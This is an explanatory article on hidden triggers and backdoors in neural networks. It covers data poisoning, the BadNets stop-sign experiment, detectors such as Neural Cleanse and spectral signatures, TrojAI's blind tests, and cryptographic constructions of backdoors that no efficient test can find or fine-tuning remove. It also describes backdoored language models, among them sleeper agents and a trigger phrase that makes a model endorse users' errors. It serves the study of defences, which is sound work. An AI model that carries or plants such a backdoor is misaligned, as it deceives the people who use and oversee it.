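# Hidden Triggers and Backdoors in Neural Networks: Detection, Removal and Comparison with Human Deception

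## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden conditional behaviour. The network behaves normally on almost every input but differently when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present. A trigger can be a patch on an image, a phrase, a date or a kind of situation. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Security researchers also call backdoors Trojans, and a language model that carries one a sleeper agent. Research on backdoors in modern networks began in 2017. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme named TrojAI to detect them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's results.

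### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on neurons, in which each connection has a strength called a weight. A neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function φ (one common choice replaces negative sums with zero):

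> a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that training also sets. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. A backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but its effect on the activations may be invisible until an input contains the trigger.

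An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives a score for each possible label. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token influences the next step.

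Training sets the weights. The developer runs the network on an example, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody writes down the rules that result from millions of such steps. The procedure lowers the loss on whatever examples it receives, without distinguishing legitimate examples from planted ones. Developers often take a trained model and train it further on a smaller set of examples. This is called fine-tuning. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

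### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Peru, adding that it might be Quito, and the model correctly answers Lima. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models on questions like this after altering a fraction of the examples. The altered questions began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and their target answers agreed with whatever the user had suggested. The resulting models correct the user's mistake unless the question begins with that phrase, in which case they endorse the mistake.

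Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the general form. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. A backdoored model follows a conditional policy:

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if T is in x
>
> p(y | x) = p_base(y | x), otherwise

The base distribution is the model's normal behaviour, and the target distribution is the payload. Because the payload is a whole distribution, it can be a fixed sentence that the model repeats in answer to any question, or a way of working, such as writing code with security holes.

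The formula alone is too broad because it also covers ordinary features, such as a model switching from one output distribution to another when asked to answer in French. The switch is a backdoor if the model's owner did not ask for it and does not know the condition that triggers it.

Real models only approximate the formula, so researchers measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary job on clean inputs, those without the trigger. A drop in clean performance would expose the attack. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor had an attack success rate near 100%, while accuracy on clean questions stayed at about 88%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also measure the false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears. For an effective backdoor, this rate is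 close to zero.

### Three points of entry

An attacker can reach a network through its training data, through the training process or through the stored weights.

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker never touches the model. The developer's own training run creates the backdoor, because a network that must fit both the ordinary and the planted examples gets a low loss by treating the trigger as a signal. Developers of large language models collect text from a vast range of public sources, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that this gives attackers many opportunities to plant material.

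Whoever runs the training process, or writes the software for it, has more control. A company that trains its model on somebody else's cloud service trusts that party with the whole procedure. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes what an attacker who does the training wants to minimise, and it amounts to a sum of two losses:

> L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

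The attacker's training objective has one term that keeps behaviour normal on clean inputs, so that the backdoor stays hidden, and another that trains the network to produce the payload on triggered inputs. The number λ sets the balance between them.

A model's weights are stored in a file, so anyone who can edit or replace that file can change the model after training. This is a practical concern with public repositories, where one altered checkpoint may reach many users. In an account of its backdoor research, Microsoft distinguishes this kind of tampering from ordinary malware, which is malicious code in the software around the model that existing scanners look for. A backdoor in the weights changes the model's numbers without adding any such code.

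These routes leave different evidence. A search of the training data can find planted examples, but it won't reveal a backdoor that somebody added later by editing the weights. The finished model is the only thing that all three routes alter. It is also often all that a buyer sees, which is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks, prompt injections and bugs

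Several other failures look like backdoors from the outside. One is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed barely visible changes to photographs that a network had classified correctly, and the network then labelled picture after picture an ostrich. Nobody had tampered with the network. The weakness arose from ordinary training, and many of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and chooses its trigger, so they don't need to compute a new alteration for each picture.

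A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer tried to block, for instance by asking it to play a character without scruples. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page that an AI assistant reads for a user. It works because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text. Both attacks are in the input and leave the model unchanged, whereas a backdoor is in the weights and persists between uses. The categories can also combine, as in the poisoning Vassilev and colleagues describe, which makes a chosen phrase work as a universal jailbreak.

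According to the same taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to plant the association and then present the trigger. This is true of triggers such as a patch or a secret phrase, but a trigger such as a date will occur without the attacker supplying it.

Backdoors are hardest to distinguish from ordinary bugs. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. When a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, the likelihood of code with severe security flaws rose by up to 50%, according to CrowdStrike, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The sensitive subjects resemble a trigger, and the flawed code resembles a payload. However, Cybersecurity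 Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suspected an unintended side effect of training it to follow the party's political line.

TrojAI's researchers encountered the same problem and called such flaws natural Trojans. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker who notices can exploit this shortcut as if somebody had planted it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Examining a model may not reveal whether somebody planted the flaw intentionally. For someone deciding whether to use the model, a natural Trojan can be as dangerous as a planted one.

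### Why testing alone fails

The obvious way to check a model is to try it on many inputs and watch what happens. For a backdoor with a secret phrase the arithmetic is discouraging. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size in Khilar's example, and a tester who can try a million phrases a second. There are 50,000² = 2.5 billion phrases of two tokens, which takes about 42 minutes. Three tokens take four years and four tokens take roughly 200,000 years. For five tokens the count is

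> 50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

and the search lasts some ten billion years. Five tokens is a realistic length. One trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is exactly that long. Some models have much larger vocabularies, too: with the 151,665 tokens of the largest that Khilar used, the count grows by a further factor of about 250.

The calculation assumes that the tester recognises the payload on sight, which is plausible for a rude sentence but much less so for a subtle flaw in a program. It also assumes that the tester must find the exact trigger, but inexact versions often work, which makes the search considerably shorter.

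Letting a model write freely and looking for anything suspicious is no substitute for a search for the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports 512 free samples from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the payload.

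### What "discontinuous" means

Engineers can test a bridge with a few loads because they rely on small changes in load having small effects. If it holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, it will hold eleven. If small changes to a network's input also had small effects, a tester could try a manageable sample of the 3 × 10²³ phrases and infer how the network would respond to the rest.

A function is continuous if small enough changes in its input produce arbitrarily small changes in its output. Lipschitz continuity is a stronger property, which requires the difference between two outputs to be at most some constant L times the difference between the inputs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists standard network layers that have this property. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains that attention lacks it for arbitrary inputs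 but has it when the size of the input vectors is bounded. So when Szegedy and colleagues wrote that networks learn "fairly discontinuous" mappings, they were describing how steep the mappings are.

A continuous function can act as a switch if it is steep enough. The most that a stack of layers can magnify a difference is the product of the layers' individual limits, so ten layers that can each magnify it at most fivefold can together magnify it almost ten million times. Such a function can stay flat over nearly all its inputs and then climb from "off" to "on" across a range so narrow that no tester happens to sample it. Text doesn't have even this narrow range, because there are no inputs between a prompt with one word and a prompt with another in its place.

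A theorem about transformers seems at first to rule this out. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of continuity for a large class of transformers that includes most modern language models. For any tolerance ε, however small, there is a threshold δ such that if two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, their outputs differ by at most ε. In one of the paper's experiments, the prompt was a row of 190 zeros, and changing one randomly chosen symbol never changed the next token in any model tested.

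The theorem does not give the size of δ, which depends on the model and may be very small for a backdoored one. A five-token trigger is also a quarter of a twenty-token question. The theorem does imply that a trigger of fixed length must lose its influence on the next token if the prompt around it grows long enough, but that length may be greater than that of any prompt people use.

For backdoors, discontinuous behaviour means a change of policy out of all proportion to the change of input that caused it. Changing "Peru" to "Chile" in a question about capitals changes the answer completely, but the model still follows the same policy of giving the right capital. Adding the trigger "Quartz ledger:" to the front of the question changes the policy itself, for every country at once. A network can behave this way even though it is a continuous function.

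### Detection rate, false-positive rate and base rate

Since testing ordinary behaviour is not enough, researchers build detectors that search for signs of a backdoor. Some need only black-box access, which means sending the model inputs and seeing its outputs, while others need white-box access, which includes the weights and activations. Certain backdoors defeat every efficient test of either kind. Detectors also miss some of the other backdoors and wrongly flag some clean models. A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags.

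What a flag is worth depends on a third number, the base rate, which is how common backdoors are among the models under test. Imagine a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a detector with a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about nine of the ten backdoored models. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. Of the 109 models under suspicion, only about 8% have a backdoor. In general, with detection rate d, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

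> share of flagged models that are backdoored = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The share would rise to nearly half if the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, but it would barely change if the detection rate rose to 100%.

The 88% comes from a real scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used to catch 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging but weak evidence about how it would perform on a large repository, because a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in twenty would still flag none of 13 about half the time. Backdoored models also outnumbered clean ones three to one in the test. Nobody knows what proportion of the models people download are backdoored, but if it is anywhere near one in a thousand, a detector's practical value depends mostly on how rarely it flags a clean model.

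## Image classifiers with a hidden trigger: the stop-sign experiment

Researchers first planted and looked for backdoors in image classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the layers, receives the trained weights and accepts them if the network does well enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer has to pass that check with a network that still misclassifies images containing the trigger. Adding a separate trigger detector would change the specified layers, so the same network must both classify ordinary images and detect the trigger.

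### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. The network was convolutional, meaning it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image to pick out local shapes. When trained on unmodified images, it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or, in some versions, a small pattern of bright pixels. Every original image is dark in that corner, so none could contain the trigger by accident.

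To plant the backdoor, the researchers copied some of the training images, added the trigger, changed the labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. In one series of experiments, they labeled triggered images of one digit as another digit, testing all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the planted label.

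A more demanding version of the attack made the network read each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, while the average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. A customer who tested only clean images would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images.

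### Traffic signs

Gu and colleagues then studied a network that finds US traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They pasted these triggers digitally onto training images of stop signs and relabelled those images as speed-limit signs.

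| Network | Clean images, average accuracy | Clean speed-limit signs, accuracy | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, a drop that isn't apparent from the averages. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, at least of the network with the bomb trigger.

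In another version, the yellow square made the network assign a sign to a random wrong class. That network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, while the network without the backdoor classified 82% correctly with the same square in place. The researchers also tested the attack outdoors by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

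The researchers then tested whether the backdoor would survive if someone adapted the network to another task. They kept the US network's convolutional layers, replaced the layers after them and trained the new layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which have five classes. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. The trigger reduced the first network's accuracy to 61.6%, but the second's only to 70.2%.

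The backdoor had survived in a weaker form. The last convolutional layer of the US network contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to triggered Swedish signs. Retraining on clean images has little effect on such neurons, because if a neuron's activation is zero throughout training, the weights leading out of it are not corrected and stay near their random starting values. This probably explains why the trigger disturbed the Swedish network's answers. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding these neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

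### Why a network learns the shortcut

A trigger is easier to learn than the task. A handwritten 7 can be slanted, crossed or smudged, so a network needs many features to recognise it. The trigger looks almost the same every time, and in the poisoned examples it predicts the label perfectly.

A simplified classifier makes this visible. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the score for the attacker's chosen label be

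> s = (evidence from the rest of the image) + u·t

where u is a weight that training can adjust. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, a poisoned example changes the loss at the rate

> ∂L/∂u = −(1 − p)·t

This expression is negative for every poisoned example, so training on each one increases u until p is close to 1. For a clean example, t is zero, which makes the whole expression zero, so clean examples don't stop u from growing, however many there are. A real network needs several layers to detect the trigger, but the same asymmetry holds as long as the detector's neurons stay inactive on clean images.

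Reese and colleagues found that attackers had more room to hide a backdoor in networks with far more weights than a simple task requires.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors by measuring how much images must change before a network gives them all the same label. Making a clean network label every image a "stop sign" requires a large change to each one, but in a backdoored network a small patch is enough to produce the attacker's chosen label. The method needs only the network and a set of correctly labelled clean images, not the poisoned training data.

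The method describes a possible trigger by two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ gives the colour of each pixel, and the mask m gives a value between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x produces

> x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a label y, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

> ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, over the clean images x

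Here f is the network, and the loss ℓ is small when the network assigns the altered images to label y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the trigger's size, and λ sets how much that size counts toward the total. The search starts with a mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the total, much as training adjusts weights. During the search, the program changes λ so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to y.

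The program repeats this for every label, which gives one trigger size per label. It then looks for a label whose trigger is unusually small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

> anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

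Suppose a network has ten labels, and the search finds triggers of size 12, 45, 47, 49, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. The median is 51. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 39, so the MAD is 4.5 and the denominator is 6.67. The label with the size-12 trigger has an index of 39 / 6.67 = 5.8, far above the threshold. No other label exceeds 1.4. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would give the suspicious label only about 2.8, because a single outlier inflates the standard deviation but barely changes the MAD.

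Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The reconstructed triggers set off the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images. In the four networks with BadNets backdoors, they appeared in the same place as the original triggers and looked roughly similar. In the other two, where the attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the search found a different and much smaller pattern that set off the same backdoor. A defender can also use a reconstructed trigger to help remove the backdoor, by adding it to correctly labelled images and training the network to ignore it.

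The method's computing time grows with the number of labels. Scanning a face recogniser with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, which a shortcut reduced to 1.3 hours. False alarms can also increase. If trigger sizes followed a bell curve, about 2% of labels without a backdoor, or some 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold. In the backdoored face recogniser, the method flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones.

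Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker has targeted few labels, that the trigger is small and that it works on images of every class. Two of the BadNets attacks break these assumptions. One makes the classifier read each digit as the next one up, so the triggered images don't all get the same label and no single label need stand out. The other uses a traffic-sign trigger meant only for stop signs. Wang and colleagues proposed an extension for triggers limited to certain classes.

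*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck and miss the patches it was designed to find. It can also construct a working trigger for a label that nobody attacked. One such pattern resembled an aeroplane, so the network classified images containing it as aeroplanes. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that the earlier searches miss triggers such as a change of style across the whole picture, because they look for a fixed pattern of pixels.

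### Finding the poisoned examples

A defender who has the training data can look for the planted examples instead. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed a method called spectral signatures in 2018. It starts from a network that has already learned from the suspect data. For each label, the defender records the activations h(x) that every training image produces in a late layer, and computes their average h̄. The next step is to find the direction v along which these activations vary most. Each image then gets a score:

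> score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

This works because the network relies on different features to label poisoned images. Suppose a share ε of the images under one label is poisoned, and their average activations lie at a distance d from those of the clean images. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. With a tenth of the images poisoned and a distance of 10, it adds 9. If the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance in the backdoor's direction rises to 10, which makes that direction easy to pick out. In most of the tests on small colour photographs, the retrained network misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a clean network did.

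Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed activation clustering in the same year. The method sorts the activations under each label into two groups. The groups tend to be similar in size in a clean class, where the split is largely arbitrary, but in a poisoned class one group is usually small and consists of the planted images. On digits and traffic signs, the groups matched the clean and poisoned images almost perfectly.

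Both methods assume that poisoned images are a minority under their label and that their activations differ noticeably from those of clean images. An attacker who controls the training can reduce that difference. A clean class that contains two kinds of image may also split into unequal groups, so a small group is a reason to inspect the images rather than proof of an attack.

### Removing idle neurons

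The trigger neurons found in BadNets led Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, who co-wrote the paper, to work with Kang Liu on a backdoor removal method called fine-pruning in 2018. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how active each neuron is and removes the least active ones until accuracy begins to fall. These neurons contribute little to the ordinary task but may include those that detect the trigger. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images to restore lost accuracy and change the remaining weights, in case the backdoor shares some neurons with the ordinary task.

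In the best case, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 percentage points. The method depends on the backdoor using neurons that are otherwise idle and that the network can do without. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their traffic-sign classifier, performance on clean images dropped rapidly. Researchers have since tried pruning on language models.

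*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering with a more selective form of removal. Its neural network has about 10,500 weights and uses 121 features to classify records of computer network traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was a particular value of a packet's time-to-live, the number that limits how many machines the packet can pass through. This value made the neural network classify malicious traffic as benign.

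Each hidden neuron in this network either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. For a given set of active neurons, the output is a weighted sum of the features, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, plus a constant. Each product βⱼxⱼ is one feature's contribution to that decision. Høyheim and colleagues cluster the records by these contributions and compare each cluster with the largest one, which they take to represent normal behaviour. A feature that contributes far more in a small cluster than in the largest one may be a trigger. A person then inspects the records to decide whether the pattern is suspicious or legitimate.

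To remove the backdoor, the program compares the paths that triggered and clean records take through the network. Without retraining, it deletes the weights that connect the suspect feature to the first hidden layer along the trigger's paths. The researchers report that this eliminated the backdoor without degrading results on normal traffic. The defender needs data that contains the trigger, although 1% of the records was enough. The network was also tiny, and its features have names that an analyst can interpret, unlike single pixels.

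### TrojAI's tests

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods on backdoors they planted themselves. TrojAI ran blind tests instead, in which research teams submitted detection programs that ran on hidden test networks without human help. Its organisers built 19,264 networks, about half of them backdoored. The rounds began with image classification in 2020 and later covered object detection, text, game-playing agents, cybersecurity and language models.

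Reese and colleagues report the results as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best programs that searched for triggers scored between 0.91 and 0.93. In a September 2022 round, the best reported score was 0.86. Scores depended heavily on how the search was implemented, since another team's trigger search reached only 0.61 in a round where the best scored 0.93. These are good scores for a test in which half the networks have backdoors, but an AUC doesn't show whether a detector's false-positive rate would be low enough for a large repository.

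The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. This was fast and worked best when the detector could learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks, but its performance declined as networks grew.

Detectors of both kinds often performed much worse when the organisers ran them on networks from a different image-classification round, although some teams improved on this over time. Changes in training settings such as the learning rate also affected many detectors.

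False positives persisted throughout the programme, partly because of natural Trojans, flaws that arise without an attacker. One team built a filter, Ex-Ray, to recognise them. When a search finds a patch that makes the classifier label images of class A as class B, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations distinguish ordinary images of A from ordinary images of B. It then finds the set that distinguishes images of A with the patch from those without it. If the two sets overlap substantially, the patch probably imitates a real feature of class B, as the aeroplane pattern did. The filter raised the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

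TrojAI also tested removal, and scored it by a measure called fidelity:

> fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. For clean networks, the score depends only on the accuracy ratio, so a treatment that makes them less accurate scores lower. On traffic-sign classifiers, simply pruning weights scored 0.52. It left an ASR of 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. A method that corrects suspicious activations while the network is running scored at least 0.94, but it had learned from 288 example networks, half of them with known backdoors. Few defenders would have such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

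They also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare, because the detectors had trouble with false positives and unfamiliar networks.

### From a few labels to open-ended text

A classifier gives the defender a complete list of suspects. If there are ten labels, the attacker's target is one of the ten, and the nine others show what a normal trigger size looks like. A language model has no such list. Its payload can be any text, and even if the defender knew that it was exactly ten tokens long, a vocabulary of 50,000 would allow

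> 50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

possible targets. Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each. If the payload is a way of working, such as writing insecure code, it is not even clear what the search should try to produce.

The methods that examine training data have the same problem. Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare images that share a label, but ordinary text has no labels, so someone would have to decide which of billions of passages should resemble one another.

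Text inputs are also harder to search, because a program cannot gradually turn one word into another the way it can brighten a pixel. TrojAI's results suggest that this is the smaller problem. In its rounds with text classifiers, which read sentences but choose from a few labels, teams got around it by searching over weighted mixtures of words, and the best scores were 0.94 and 0.95.

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1 in the language-model round of April 2024, but the test contained only 12 models, and their backdoors all produced fixed sequences of tokens. The organisers later collected 12 backdoored models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time and ran the four teams' best detectors on them. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible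 for today's large language models.

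## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

TrojAI's detectors relied on particular traces, such as an unusually small trigger or odd statistics in the weights, and an attacker who knows which traces a detector relies on can try to avoid leaving them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every efficient detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

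Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own records and finds nothing wrong. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants. Unlike the yellow square on a stop sign, the trigger can be different for every input.

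### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The definition takes the form of a test. Someone trains a classifier, either honestly or with a backdoor, and hands it to a tester, who has to guess which it is. The tester's advantage is

> advantage = |P(tester says "backdoored", if it is) − P(tester says "backdoored", if it is not)|

A tester's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and flipping a coin has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. An efficient tester that flagged 90% of the backdoored models would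 therefore also flag about 90% of the honest ones.

Black-box undetectability holds against testers who can only query the classifier. White-box undetectability is stronger because it also holds against testers who have the weights and the training data.

### A classifier that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer produces it with a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check it. Phones use signatures to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. A phone contains the verification key, but its owner can't use it to sign a fake update, even after collecting the signatures of many genuine ones.

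To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside an ordinary classifier h. The check divides each input into the main content w, a bit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a string σ where a signature might be. The backdoored classifier h̃ follows the rule

> h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
>
> h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

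In an ordinary input, σ has practically no chance of passing the check. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves w alone, sets y and replaces σ with the matching signature. Testers who only send queries would also miss a fixed password, but anyone who read the password off the weights could use it. The signature check avoids this because it contains only the verification key, which recognises triggers but does not help anyone make them.

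The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to the classifier from any training procedure. In the proof, the original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find a difference, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the signing key, which no efficient program can do if the signature scheme is secure.

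Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, fails for the same reason. Even someone with all the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing triggered inputs from earlier attacks doesn't help either, because a signature for one message is not valid for another. However, someone who reads the weights may discover the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, in which the signature check added considerable computing time.

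Fine-tuning is also unlikely to remove the backdoor, because the signature check, like the trigger neurons in BadNets, stays inactive on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make a whole network immune to fine-tuning. The attacker combines three copies of it into one network that outputs their majority vote. A change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so it never changes the result. No such change lowers the loss, so training leaves the network as it was. A customer who tried to adapt such a network to a new task would probably notice that something was wrong.

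### A backdoor in the random numbers

White-box undetectability requires weights that look normal under any efficient examination. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for Random Fourier Features, a training method in which most of the weights are random numbers that never change. For an input x, the classifier computes

> sign of: w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Each g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and g·x means multiplying each entry of g by the matching entry of x and adding up the products. The b's are also random, and training sets only the w's.

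The attacker draws the g's from a slightly different distribution. For a secret list of numbers k, which serves as the backdoor key, g·k is almost always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore reverses the sign of every cosine:

> cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π·g·k) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Suppose g·x + b is 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If g·k is 3.5, adding the key raises the total to 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. The same happens in every term, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The company has used exactly the data and the training program that the customer ordered, and has tampered only with the random number generator.

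Honestly sampled g's form a round cloud of points, while the attacker's lie in thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call the attacker's distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only along the direction of k, and nobody knows an efficient way to find that direction among thousands of dimensions. Methods such as spectral signatures, which look for directions with unusual variance, do not reveal it.

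The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the shortest distance between any two of its points. Cryptographers use such problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If a program could distinguish backdoored classifiers from clean ones, anyone could test whether a batch of g's came from the pancake distribution by training the w's on top of them and running the program on the resulting classifier. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already proved that an efficient test of this kind would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

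A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights and the common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero. The attacker makes the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting that direction would be as hard as the planted clique problem, which resembles finding a small group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network of people. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this guarantee is weaker than usual in cryptography, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero too slowly to count as negligible.

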